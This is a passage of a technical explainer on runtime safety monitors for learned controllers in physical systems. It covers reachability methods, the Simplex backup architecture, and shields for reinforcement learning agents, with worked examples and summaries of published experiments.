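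If the plant's equations are polynomials, *sum-of-squares optimisation* can search for such a function automatically. Proving that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but easy if it is written as a sum of squares. For example, x² + 2xy + 2y² equals (x + y)² + y², so it can't be negative. The computer looks for coefficients that make every required inequality a sum of squares, and reliable algorithms exist for this kind of problem. A condition of degree four requires a table of 45 by 45 numbers for eight variables and 105 by 105 for 13. This is far smaller than a grid, though Hobbs and colleagues still describe the computation required as moderate to high. The table grows quickly with the degree of the polynomial, and a low-degree polynomial may describe only a small part of the kernel. Engineers also have to approximate sines, friction and other non-polynomial terms and account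 for the error.

### Following sets of states forward

The methods so far work out a whole safe set in advance, whereas *set propagation* starts from the plant's current state. It encloses the plant's possible states in a simple shape, such as a box, then repeatedly calculates a new shape certain to contain every state the plant could reach a moment later. If none of these shapes touches an obstacle, the plant cannot collide with one during the period covered.

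Suppose the vehicle is 15 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 10 metres per second, and can accelerate or brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, its speed is between 9.5 and 10.5 metres per second and its distance from the wall is between 13.975 and 14.025 metres. The box formed by these two ranges includes the state with the highest speed and the greatest distance. The vehicle can't reach that state, because accelerating to the highest speed would bring it nearer the wall. The next step of the calculation has to allow for such impossible states too. These errors accumulate, and after many steps the box may touch an obstacle that the vehicle could never hit.

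Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, ran this calculation on board a one-tenth-scale car. At each decision, their monitor computed the set of states that would follow from the learned controller's command over a short period. If that set overlapped an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, a safety controller took over. The monitor never analyzed the learned controller itself, so the researchers could use the same monitor with several controllers. They assumed that other cars would hold their speed and direction for the period.

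A vehicle can avoid a collision for one second and still finish that second moving too fast to stop in time. The calculation can therefore prove safety for all later time only if it ends in a set of states already known to be safe.

### Simulating a backup manoeuvre

Small safe sets of this kind are often easy to find. A parked car is safe as long as nothing hits it. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, but it can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can stay in an orbit at a distance from other spacecraft.

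The monitor can therefore test individual states instead of computing the full safe set. It simulates the backup controller from a given state and checks that the plant breaks no constraint on the way and ends in the small known set. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a modified F-16 and cites a theorem that the states passing both checks form a control invariant set. This holds because the backup controller keeps the plant on a path that has already passed, then in the known set for ever.

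This takes much less computation than using a grid. Simulating a two-second manoeuvre with eight state variables and time steps of a hundredth of a second requires about 1,600 variable updates. Hobbs and colleagues call the result an *implicit* safe set, and they call a set *explicit* if engineers have described it by a formula or a table. An implicit set is easier to keep up to date. If rain halves the grip, the monitor simulates with the lower braking limit, whereas a table of safe states would have to be recomputed.

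If the simulation runs in steps of a hundredth of a second, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second moves ten centimetres between steps and could clip an obstacle without the monitor detecting it. A margin around the obstacle solves this. Errors in the forecast are harder to handle, because they can grow with the length of the manoeuvre. The monitor counts a state as safe only if its backup manoeuvre works. Suppose the vehicle must move one metre sideways to miss a narrow post in the road. If its tyres can provide 5 m/s² in any direction, braking from 10 metres per second takes 10 metres, but swerving takes only about 6.3. A monitor that simulates only braking will intervene earlier than necessary. It could simulate both manoeuvres and accept a state if either works, but this requires a second simulation.

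### What limits on actions make easier

Tighter actuator limits shrink the set of states the plant can reach. If a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second can change its speed by at most 5 metres per second each second, its possible positions one second later span five metres. If it can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second, they span one metre, and the monitor can rule out a collision in many more situations.

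When the controller chooses commands from a list, limits that shorten the list also reduce the number of cases to check. Choosing among five commands ten times gives almost ten million possible sequences, while choosing between two gives 1,024. In finite models, a computer can often solve the game between controller and environment exactly.

When commands vary continuously, limiting them lets the designer compute the worst case without knowing what the learned controller will do before the monitor's next decision. The braking formula, for example, has no finite result unless acceleration is limited. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to a set of formal driving rules, allows a car to behave arbitrarily during its response time because the worst it can do is accelerate at the maximum rate.

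Limits on the backup controller's commands make the safe set hard to find. If brakes could be arbitrarily strong, the vehicle could stop from any speed in any distance, and every state short of the wall would be safe. Singletary and colleagues note that systematic methods exist for constructing control invariant sets when commands are unbounded, but that the task becomes quite difficult when commands are bounded.

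Actuator limits usually don't reduce the number of state variables either. A robot arm with four joints has eight variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and it still has eight after the designer fits weaker motors. Locking one joint reduces the number to six and the grid from 10¹⁶ cells to 10¹², but the arm may then be unable to do its job.

An uncertain environment also remains a problem, because limits on a machine do not limit the people and vehicles around it. Mitsch and colleagues extended their proof to obstacles that may move in any direction below a known speed. For the vehicle in the first row of the table, a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second increases the required distance by 3.3 metres, to 15.35 metres. With moving obstacles, the proof guarantees only that the robot will have stopped before any contact, since a person can still walk into a stationary robot.

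*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced the driving rules, shows how much the safe distance depends on assumptions about other drivers. The safe distance behind another car is the distance given by the braking formula minus the distance the front car needs to stop. If both cars are travelling at 10 m/s and the front car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the required gap falls from 12.05 to 5.8 metres. The proof no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than that. Assuming that the front car might stop instantly brings the gap back to 12.05 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this assumption would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the assumed values. The choice is partly a policy decision, because it determines how much risk to accept in return for usable roads.

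### Learned approximations and their guarantees

A neural network can represent the value function of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability without a grid. *DeepReach*, a method from 2021, trains such a network by testing it at randomly chosen states and correcting its errors. The network never satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation exactly, and where its value is too high, it can classify an unsafe state as safe. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that such approximations generally come with no guarantee of correctness.

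Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, try to push the errors to the safe side by training the network towards a slightly lowered value function and penalising errors in the dangerous direction more heavily. They prove that the exact solution of the altered equation never classifies an unsafe state as safe, but the proof does not cover the trained network, which only approximates that solution. To estimate the remaining error, they test the equation at 200,000 random points. The resulting bound holds, with 99.9% confidence, on 99% of the region they sampled, but a proof of safety would need it to hold everywhere.

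In a six-variable simulation of one aircraft pursuing another, ConDR classified 0.06% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.23% for DeepReach and 1.96% for MADR, a method from 2025. Givens and colleagues then used each network as a monitor and started the aircraft in states that a grid calculation had shown to be safe. Against an opponent whose moves were computed to cause collisions, aircraft protected by ConDR still collided in 7.8% of runs, compared with 9.8% for DeepReach and 16% with no protection. An exact monitor that acted without delay should have prevented all of these collisions. On a 13-variable quadrotor, ConDR reduced collisions from 8.5% to 5.2%. A grid calculation isn't feasible with that many variables, so the safe starting states couldn't be identified, and some of the collisions may have been unavoidable.

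A guarantee for 99% of randomly sampled states is also weaker than it sounds for a learned controller. If the controller earns the most reward near the boundary of the safe set, training may lead it to spend much of its time there, where mistakes about safety matter most.

A new arrangement of obstacles normally requires a new calculation. In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) address this with a neural network that takes the arrangement as input and estimates from which states a robot can return to a safe region without a collision. The network is fast enough to use during operation. They then use a statistical test to select the largest set of states that meets a chosen level of safety, so this guarantee is also probabilistic.

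To recover a full guarantee, engineers would have to verify the network that represents the safe set. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds this verification into training, but the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Unlike a proof about the learned controller, a proof about the safe-set network would still hold after engineers retrained the controller. The network's size is also a serious obstacle to verification. The networks that Givens and colleagues trained have over half a million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in the aircraft collision-avoidance networks of the verification competition.

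## Handing over to a simple verified controller: the Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture needs only a set of states from which one particular controller, chosen for its simplicity, can keep the plant safe. This set, called the controller's *recoverable region*, is usually much easier to find than the whole viability kernel.

The design combines a learned controller, a backup controller that engineers have verified for every starting state in its recoverable region, and a monitor that switches between them. Musau and colleagues compare it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the pupil may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

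### Why a simple backup is enough

In Sha's sorting example, a slow verified routine takes over if a fast unverified one fails. This guarantees a correctly sorted list within the fast routine's time limit plus the slow routine's running time. A programmer can shorten this guaranteed time by verifying a faster fallback, without changing the unverified routine. In a machine, the backup controller likewise sets the worst performance, and the learned controller improves on it when it works.

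The argument depends on safety being easier to achieve than good performance. A backup that only has to stop a vehicle doesn't have to plan a route or keep passengers comfortable, so it can be short enough to verify. Sha measures a program's complexity by the number of states that someone still has to check, and he counts that number as zero once the program has a formal proof. A long program can therefore serve as a backup if someone has already verified it.

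Sha's examples include an autopilot that meets Level A, the strictest level of the aviation software standard DO-178B. It takes steering commands from a guidance system that is too complex to meet any level stricter than C, but the combined system must meet Level A. On the Boeing 777, the backup uses control laws from the 747, which Sha regards as simple because they had been in use for over 25 years. Long use is weaker evidence than a proof, as the Therac-20's misleading safety record showed.

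### Designing the switch for a linear plant

If the plant is linear and its constraints are too, engineers can compute both the backup and the switching rule with a standard method, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. They start with a model

rate of change of x = Ax + Bu,

where A and B are tables of fixed numbers (matrices). The backup law is u = Kx, so each command is a weighted sum of the state variables. Engineers write every state constraint in the form a·x ≤ 1. Because the backup's command depends only on the state, an actuator limit becomes a constraint on the state too: Kx must stay between −m and m, where m is the largest permitted command.

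They then look for an ellipsoid, the set of states where V = xᵀPx is at most 1, that satisfies all of these constraints and that the backup never leaves. If Q is the inverse of P, there are three conditions for a plant with one actuator:

- (A + BK)Q + Q(A + BK)ᵀ is negative definite, which means that V falls under the backup law everywhere except at rest;
- aᵀQa ≤ 1 for each state constraint, which keeps the ellipsoid inside it;
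- KQKᵀ ≤ m², which keeps the backup's commands within the actuator limit.

The unknown numbers in Q appear only linearly, so these conditions are *linear matrix inequalities*. Reliable algorithms can find the Q that gives the ellipsoid the largest volume.

The cart from the previous section shows how restrictive the third condition can be. Its position p and speed s must stay between −1 and 1, its backup law is u = −p − s, and V = 1.2p² + 0.2ps + 1.1s². The levels and areas below come from applying the three conditions to this cart, not from a published source.

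With no actuator limit, the conditions certify every state with V up to 1, and the ellipse could grow to V = 1.09 before touching the edge of the square. But at some states on the ellipse V = 1, the backup controller commands an acceleration of 1.27. To keep every command within an actuator limit of 1, the designer has to shrink the ellipse to V ≤ 0.62, which removes 38% of its area. Halving the limit to 0.5 shrinks the ellipse to V ≤ 0.16, which leaves a quarter of the remaining area.

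Most of this loss comes from the method, since halving the actuator limit shrinks the cart's viability kernel by only 9%. The third condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, because a backup may command more than the actuator can deliver and still keep the plant safe. The cart's backup does this for V ≤ 1, as noted in the previous section, though proving it takes a separate calculation.

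The shape of the ellipse also affects how many states it can cover. For the same law and a limit of 1, the largest ellipse that meets all three conditions is p² + ps + s² ≤ 0.75, which has 59% more area than V ≤ 0.62. It is tilted to include more states in which the cart is already moving back towards the centre, because the backup needs little force in those states.

The switching test is then a short calculation. Suppose the cart is at position 0.5, moving outward at speed 0.4, and the monitor runs the test every tenth of a second. If the learned controller commands full outward acceleration, the cart's next state will be p = 0.545 and s = 0.5, where p² + ps + s² is 0.82, so the monitor switches to the backup. If the learned controller commands the cart to coast, the value is 0.67 and the monitor lets the command through.

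Lowering the actuator limit can shrink the ellipsoid much more when the plant has more state variables. If the backup law and the ellipsoid's shape stay the same, and only the actuator limit determines its size, halving the limit halves every axis. This leaves 1/16 of the volume with four variables and 1/256 with eight.

### Giving control back

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), once the monitor in the original Simplex design rejected a command, the unverified controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. This kind of switch, called *latched*, suits a laboratory trial of new software, where an engineer wants to find out what went wrong before continuing. A delivery robot with a latched switch would abandon its trip after one rejected command. An *unlatched* switch automatically returns control to the unverified controller once the plant has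 recovered.

If an unlatched switch used the same boundary in both directions, the two controllers might alternate at every step. Engineers therefore make the test for returning control to the learned controller stricter than the test for taking it away. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, using a real pendulum that must balance upright at the end of a rotating arm. The learned controller was a neural network with 769 parameters, and the backup was a law of the form u = Kx with an ellipsoid around the balanced position. The monitor switched to the backup when V reached 1 and returned control when V fell below 0.1. With four state variables, the region for returning control has 1% of the ellipsoid's volume.

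When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which brought the pendulum back near balance. The monitor then reactivated the network. Computing V took less than half a microsecond, whereas the network could take almost the full four milliseconds allowed to compute a command.

This was a demonstration rather than a proof, because the monitor checked the pendulum's current state instead of predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could in principle take the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacted. They accepted the risk because their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region and this never happened in their experiments. They also simulated the backup controller from many states on the ellipsoid's boundary, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and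 it never failed.

### Retraining the controller while the backup drives

A controller that has proposed a dangerous command may propose it again as soon as it regains control. To prevent this, Neural Simplex retrains the neural network controller while the backup controls the plant. The network keeps proposing commands, but they go to a simulator instead of the plant, and the training penalises any that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable region.

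Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its backup braked to a stop, turned to a clear heading and moved off. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second, their settings make the backup take over at about 41 centimetres from an obstacle, and control returns only at 81 centimetres or more. In 10,000 runs, the backup took over in 456, which gave the network about 71,000 retraining updates. The researchers then ran the network without a backup from 1,000 starting points:

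| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Runs with an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Runs that ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, presumably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover had met. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the gain could be smaller in an unfamiliar area. The monitor has to stay in place after retraining because eight failures remained.

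The penalty was essential. In a separate pendulum simulation, the researchers trained some networks only on the safe commands that replaced their unsafe ones. All of them later produced an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs. Networks penalized for their own unsafe proposals produced none. The first group probably failed because they never learned that their original proposals were bad.

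Neural Simplex can return control to the retrained network when a simulation of that network shows that the monitor would not have to intervene again soon. SOTER, a 2019 framework for programming robots with built-in backups, is stricter and returns control only if the robot would stay safe for the next two time steps whatever the controller did. Phan and colleagues consider this unnecessarily conservative because it ignores what the controller is likely to do. Either rule is safe as long as the monitor keeps checking every command, so the choice mostly affects how often control switches between the two controllers.

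### Checking recovery during operation

An ellipsoid computed in advance often covers only a small part of a nonlinear plant's recoverable region, so the monitor intervenes too early. One remedy is *real-time reachability*, which runs the set propagation described in the previous section while the plant operates.

The monitor on Musau and colleagues' one-tenth-scale cars has 25 milliseconds to check one second ahead. It starts with coarse time steps and, if time remains, repeats the calculation with steps half as long. The shorter steps shrink the boxes and remove some false alarms. After a switch, the learned controller takes over again once it has proposed only safe commands for 1.5 seconds.

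The researchers simulated races with three controllers: one that followed the centre line, one that steered for the widest gap, and a neural network that steered by camera. They ran each at three speeds, with different numbers of cars, and with and without obstacles. The totals below are added up from their published percentages.

| Controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, with monitor |
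|---|---|---|
| Centre-line follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Musau and colleagues write that collisions fell for all three controllers, but their table shows an increase for the gap follower. The gap follower had ten collisions with the monitor running, all at the lowest speed and in settings where it had none without the monitor. The researchers had not verified the backup, a cautious version of the gap follower that drives at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stops if an obstacle comes within half a metre. The other cars drove at 0.5 metres per second, so some may have run into it. Even a good monitor cannot guarantee safety if the backup can crash.

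Making the monitor look much further ahead eliminated the collisions in later runs, but the backup then drove far more of the time. The backup also drove more when there was uncertainty about the car. When the model and the car's position were known exactly, the camera network drove about 80% of the time. This fell to 38% when the monitor allowed for errors of 45% in the model's parameters, and to under 2% when the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors.

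### Backups that nobody has verified

Proving that a backup works from every state in a large region can be very difficult, especially if the backup is itself a neural network. Black-Box Simplex, designed by Mehmood and colleagues, avoids the need for this proof by having the monitor check each plan the backup proposes.

The monitor always keeps a plan, a sequence of commands that it has already found safe and that ends in a command the plant can repeat forever. The learned controller proposes one command, the backup controller extends it into a full plan, and the monitor simulates that plan. If the new plan is safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one and sends the learned controller's command. If the new plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the monitor sends the next command from the old plan.

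The plant stays safe even if both controllers are wrong, because the first stored plan is safe and the monitor only replaces it with another safe plan. A poor backup controller only makes the monitor reject more commands. The monitor and the plant model still have to be correct, and the plant has to start with a safe plan.

In one simulation, 12 robots each crossed a circle to the opposite side. The monitor rejected ten plans, but every robot arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

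The second test used a detailed simulation of F-16s that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were designed for two aircraft, so larger groups were a deliberately difficult test. Mehmood and colleagues compared the networks alone with Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

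| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

Both methods were safe with four aircraft, and the smaller distance is better because the aircraft made shorter detours. The 15 aircraft circled one another as if at a roundabout, though nobody had programmed them to. Together they have 240 state variables, far too many for a grid.

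These were single scenarios in which the monitor's model matched the simulated aircraft exactly. Computing time would also be a problem in flight. The monitor decided every two seconds, and the researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 15 aircraft only about seven seconds ahead. If the monitor ran out of time, the aircraft would safely continue on the stored plan but might make little progress.

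### Several backups, or several learned parts

A single backup controller may be good at some recoveries and poor at others. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) therefore give the monitor several to choose from. Their example is a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path. Before the robot operates, they compute the states from which each backup can recover on bends of different sharpness. During operation, the monitor estimates a range for the sharpness of the path ahead and looks up the states that are safe for that range. It allows a command if at least one backup could recover from the resulting state.

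This moves most of the work to the design stage. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, under a tenth of the time between commands. Jäger and colleagues report that the robot remained safe when they injected faults and when a network trained to imitate another controller drove it. However, the robot's recovery depends on only two state variables, its distance from the path and its heading error. The method divides the range of each variable into cells, so it would need far more computation for a plant with more variables, such as the F-16. It also needs a correct estimate of the path ahead, covering the longest time the recovery might take.

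When a machine has several learned controllers, giving each its own independent switch to a backup may not be enough. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a rover that has one controller for choosing destinations and another for steering. When the battery runs low, the backup for choosing destinations sends the rover back to the last power station, assuming that the return trip will use no more energy than the outward trip did. Only the backup for steering guarantees this, so both controllers must switch together. The researchers proved that the rover never runs out of power under this rule.

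### Abrupt switches and plants that cannot stop

Abrupt switches cause discomfort and wear, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can also make a plant unstable if the designer does not handle it properly. The monitor still keeps the plant inside the recoverable region, though the mission may take longer. Separate thresholds for leaving and returning reduce the number of switches but not their size. If the actuator cannot move fast enough, the designer has to include its present position in the plant's state, since otherwise the model predicts a recovery that the hardware cannot carry out.

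Jäger and colleagues argue that a safety filter may have to solve a difficult optimisation problem at every step and can make the command oscillate rapidly near the boundary, while a smooth blend of the two controllers is hard to prove safe. They recommend Simplex over these alternatives for machines with little computing power. Their argument, which introduces their own Simplex design, applies less to plants for which the filter's calculation is easy.

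Aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Mehmood and colleagues ended each plan with a safe motion. Their first stored plan had every F-16 fly in its own circle, and later plans had to end with the aircraft moving steadily apart. These motions stay safe forever only in the model, because a real aircraft runs out of fuel. They give a person or another controller time to find a way to land.

An artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and delivers insulin, is an even harder case. The controller can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so the most a backup can do is turn off the pump. In their Neural Simplex experiments, Phan and colleagues used this backup with a monitor that rejected any dose from which blood sugar could later fall too low. But turning off the pump does nothing to stop blood sugar from rising too high. With a latched switch, the patient would get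 no more insulin until someone intervened. Safety therefore also requires returning control to the AI controller, and the proof about low blood sugar does not cover this.

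## Blocking a learning agent's unsafe choices: shields for finite action sets

A Simplex switch takes all control away from the learned controller. If the controller picks from a short list of commands, such as left, right and stop, a shield can instead remove the dangerous commands and let the controller choose among the rest.

Researchers developed such shields mainly for reinforcement learning, where the learned controller is usually called the *agent*. An agent starts without knowing which actions earn reward, so it has to *explore*, which early in training means acting almost at random. A robot exploring near a staircase will probably fall down it, perhaps many times. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to compute a shield that protects the agent during training as well as afterwards.

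### Writing the rule and solving the game

The designer first writes the safety rule in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time. It includes the operators G ("at every step from now on") and X ("at the next step"). To protect a valve from wear, for instance, a designer may require it to stay closed for at least three steps whenever it closes:

G((open and X closed) → (XX closed and XXX closed)).

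In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. Standard software turns the formula into a small automaton whose state records just enough of the past to detect a violation. Here the state records the valve's setting and how long the valve has had that setting.

The method works for rules whose violation always shows up within a finite time. It does not cover "someone must eventually refill the tank", because the tank could always be refilled later. The original method also needed conditions that are simply true or false. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) extended it to rules that compare numbers. In the paper's example, one quantity must not exceed another, which is currently 10, so the shield changes a proposed 11 to 10.

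The designer also supplies a model that lists what may happen after each action in each state. The model needs no probabilities, but it has to include everything that can really happen. The algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent picks the worst outcome the model allows:

1. List every combination of plant state and automaton memory, and delete those that already break the rule.
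2. In each remaining state, cross out every action that could lead to a deleted state.
3. Delete any state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The shield is the list of surviving actions for each surviving state. The surviving states form the model's viability kernel. The procedure closely resembles the grid calculation for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, except that it keeps or deletes each state instead of assigning it a number.

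Every surviving state has at least one action that can lead only to surviving states. So an agent that starts in a surviving state and chooses from the list never breaks the rule and never runs out of permitted actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

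### A tank with a slow valve

The example below is a scaled-down version of Alshiekh and colleagues' hot-water tank. Its numbers come from working through the algorithm by hand, not from a published source. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and must learn which water levels are cheapest to keep hot. The level, in whole units, must stay between 1 and 9. While the valve is open, the level changes by 0 to +2 units per step, depending on how much water people draw and how fast it flows in. While the valve is closed, the level changes by −1 to 0 units per step. After each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for three steps.

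A state consists of the level, the valve's setting and the number of further steps (none, one or two) for which the valve must keep that setting. This makes 54 states. The first pass deletes six of them. Four have the water at 8 or 9 and a valve that must stay open, since the level could reach 10. The other two have the water at 1 and a valve that must stay closed. The second pass deletes three more, in which the valve must keep its setting for two more steps: levels 6 and 7 with the valve open, and level 2 with it closed. From level 6, for example, the water could rise to 8 with the valve still stuck open, and the first pass has already deleted that state. The third pass changes nothing, so 45 states survive. Whenever the agent is free to switch, the shield permits the following:

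| Level | Valve now open | Valve now closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay open | open |
| 2–3 | stay open | either |
| 4–7 | either | stay closed |
| 8–9 | close | stay closed |

The agent must not close the valve at level 3, because the tank could lose three units before the valve can reopen. It must not open the valve at level 4, because the tank could gain six units.

This shield is safe but rather restrictive, since the agent has a real choice in only six of the 18 situations in the table. With the larger 100-litre tank of the original example, the same arithmetic gives the agent a choice in 186 of 198 situations, or about 94%. A shield restricts an agent most when a single decision can move the plant across a large part of its safe range.

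Now suppose a larger valve can add up to 3 units per step. Once opened, it must stay open for three steps and can add up to nine units, so the water could reach 10 even from level 1. The shield must therefore forbid opening the valve at every level. The valve can't stay closed at level 1 either, because the tank might run dry, so the algorithm deletes the state with the water at level 1 and the valve closed. It then deletes level 2 with the valve closed, because the water could fall to level 1, and so on up to level 9. With no closed states left, an open valve can never close, so the algorithm deletes the open states too, from the highest level down. No states remain, so no shield exists.

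Rodríguez and colleagues call such a rule *unrealisable*. Training cannot help, because no controller could guarantee to keep the rule. The designer has to change the machine or the rule. Limiting the valve to 2 units again, raising the permitted level to 10, or shortening the compulsory wait to two steps would each work.

A limit can also be too tight. If the designer caps the inflow at half a unit per step while people may draw a whole unit per step, the level can fall by half a unit per step even with the valve always open. A full tank could then drop below level 1 in 17 steps under any controller.

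### Before or after the agent chooses

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. For the agent, this is equivalent to a different environment with fewer actions in some states. Any learning algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy in an ordinary environment of this type will therefore also find the best one under the shield. The agent generally needs access to the shield's memory, such as how long the valve has been open, because otherwise the list changes for reasons the agent can't observe. The algorithm must also handle a changing list, and only some can.

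A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose any action, then replaces the choice if it is unsafe. It works with any learning algorithm, and even with a fully trained agent that was not designed to have a shield. The designer must then decide what the agent should learn from a choice that was replaced. Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at level 5, and the shield keeps the valve closed. The designer can penalise the attempt, which teaches the agent to avoid it, though some unsafe choices may remain after training. Alternatively, the attempt can be credited with whatever reward the closed valve earned. The agent then learns that "open" is as good as "closed" at level 5, which is harmless as long as the shield stays in place. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield permanently under both options, which avoids the failures that Phan and colleagues saw in their unprotected pendulum networks.

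The agent can also rank several actions instead of submitting just one. The shield selects the highest-ranked safe action, and the agent can update its estimates for that action and for every action the shield rejected.

### The first experiments

The same researchers tested shields in four simulated settings. The game for the full-size tank had 602 states, and the computer produced the shield in less than a second. All the agents learned the best policy, but those with a shield learned it much sooner.

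In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or standing on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing a shield for this task took two seconds. A second grid, 15 by 9, had a moving opponent to avoid, and its shield took 0.6 seconds to compute. Only unshielded robots ever had negative total rewards. Heavy penalties were a poor substitute for a shield, because in the smaller grid an unshielded robot that received them never reached the maximum reward. In the larger grid, the only robot to find the best route ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones.

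In the third test, a learning agent drove a car around a block in a space 480 pixels wide. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training.

The last test was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented all violations of the two rules it enforced and did not change the agent's score. However, the shield read the oxygen level, the depth and the number of divers on board directly from the game's simulator, while the agent received only the screen image. A real machine would need sensors to measure such quantities.

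A shield can speed up learning because it spares the agent from discovering each danger by trial and error, so more of its experience goes into the task. This holds when unsafe actions also reduce the reward, as they did here. When breaking the rule would earn more reward, a shield must lower the reward the agent can achieve.

### Accepting a small risk

The game assumes the worst outcome at every step, which sometimes leaves no safe action. For example, if a robot crossing an icy floor beside a drop might slip over the edge whatever it does, the algorithm deletes every state on the ice. A *probabilistic* shield instead uses a model that includes the probability of each outcome, and blocks an action only when its risk is too high.

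*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. To compute it, the program multiplies the probability of reaching each possible next state by the lowest risk achievable from there, then adds up the results. Suppose a step takes the robot to a perfectly safe tile 90% of the time, and 10% of the time to a tile where even the safest behaviour breaks the rule 5% of the time. The step's risk is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. A shield would allow the step if its threshold were 1% but block it if the threshold were 0.1%.

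With a fixed risk threshold, the agent may reach a state where every action exceeds it. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then permits only the least risky actions. Another solution is to set the threshold relative to the safest available action. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 thesis, gives the example of a shield that permits up to twice the minimum risk, so if the safest behaviour fails 10% of the time, an action that fails 20% of the time is acceptable. Such a shield always permits at least one action, but it is most lenient in the most dangerous situations. If the safest action has a 40% risk, the shield also permits one with an 80% risk.

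Limiting the risk of each decision does not limit the total risk. An agent that takes an independent 1% chance of disaster at each of 100 decisions has a 63% chance of disaster overall. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore limits the risk over the whole run. Its method looks for the policy that earns the most reward among those whose probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays below a chosen cap.

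Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields with Tempestpy, a library they wrote so that people without training in formal methods could add shields to ordinary reinforcement learning programs. In one simulated world, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping in the direction a tile sloped. Shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

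In the other world, an adversary patrolled the route to the goal. The shield allowed no risk and guarded against any move the adversary might make, although the adversary actually followed a fixed path. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent never learned to evade the adversary well, and its rewards stayed low. These results are averages over five runs in small grid worlds. Tempestpy stores every state of its model individually, which its developers acknowledge limits it to small problems.

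### Computing the shield during operation

Like the grids used for reachability, a complete table of states soon becomes too large to compute. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) compute only the part the agent will need next. They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake through corridors and must avoid the other. The agent makes decisions only at corners and crossings. While its snake travels down a corridor, the program calculates the collision risk of each choice at the next crossing, and it can update the result if the opponent turns.

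When the program looked up to 17 moves ahead, each of the 200 computations the researchers timed took less than a second. At 20 moves, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Close to 30 moves, the average exceeded ten seconds. An earlier shield for a similar game, which the researchers cite for comparison, was computed in full beforehand and took about six hours for a lookahead of ten moves.

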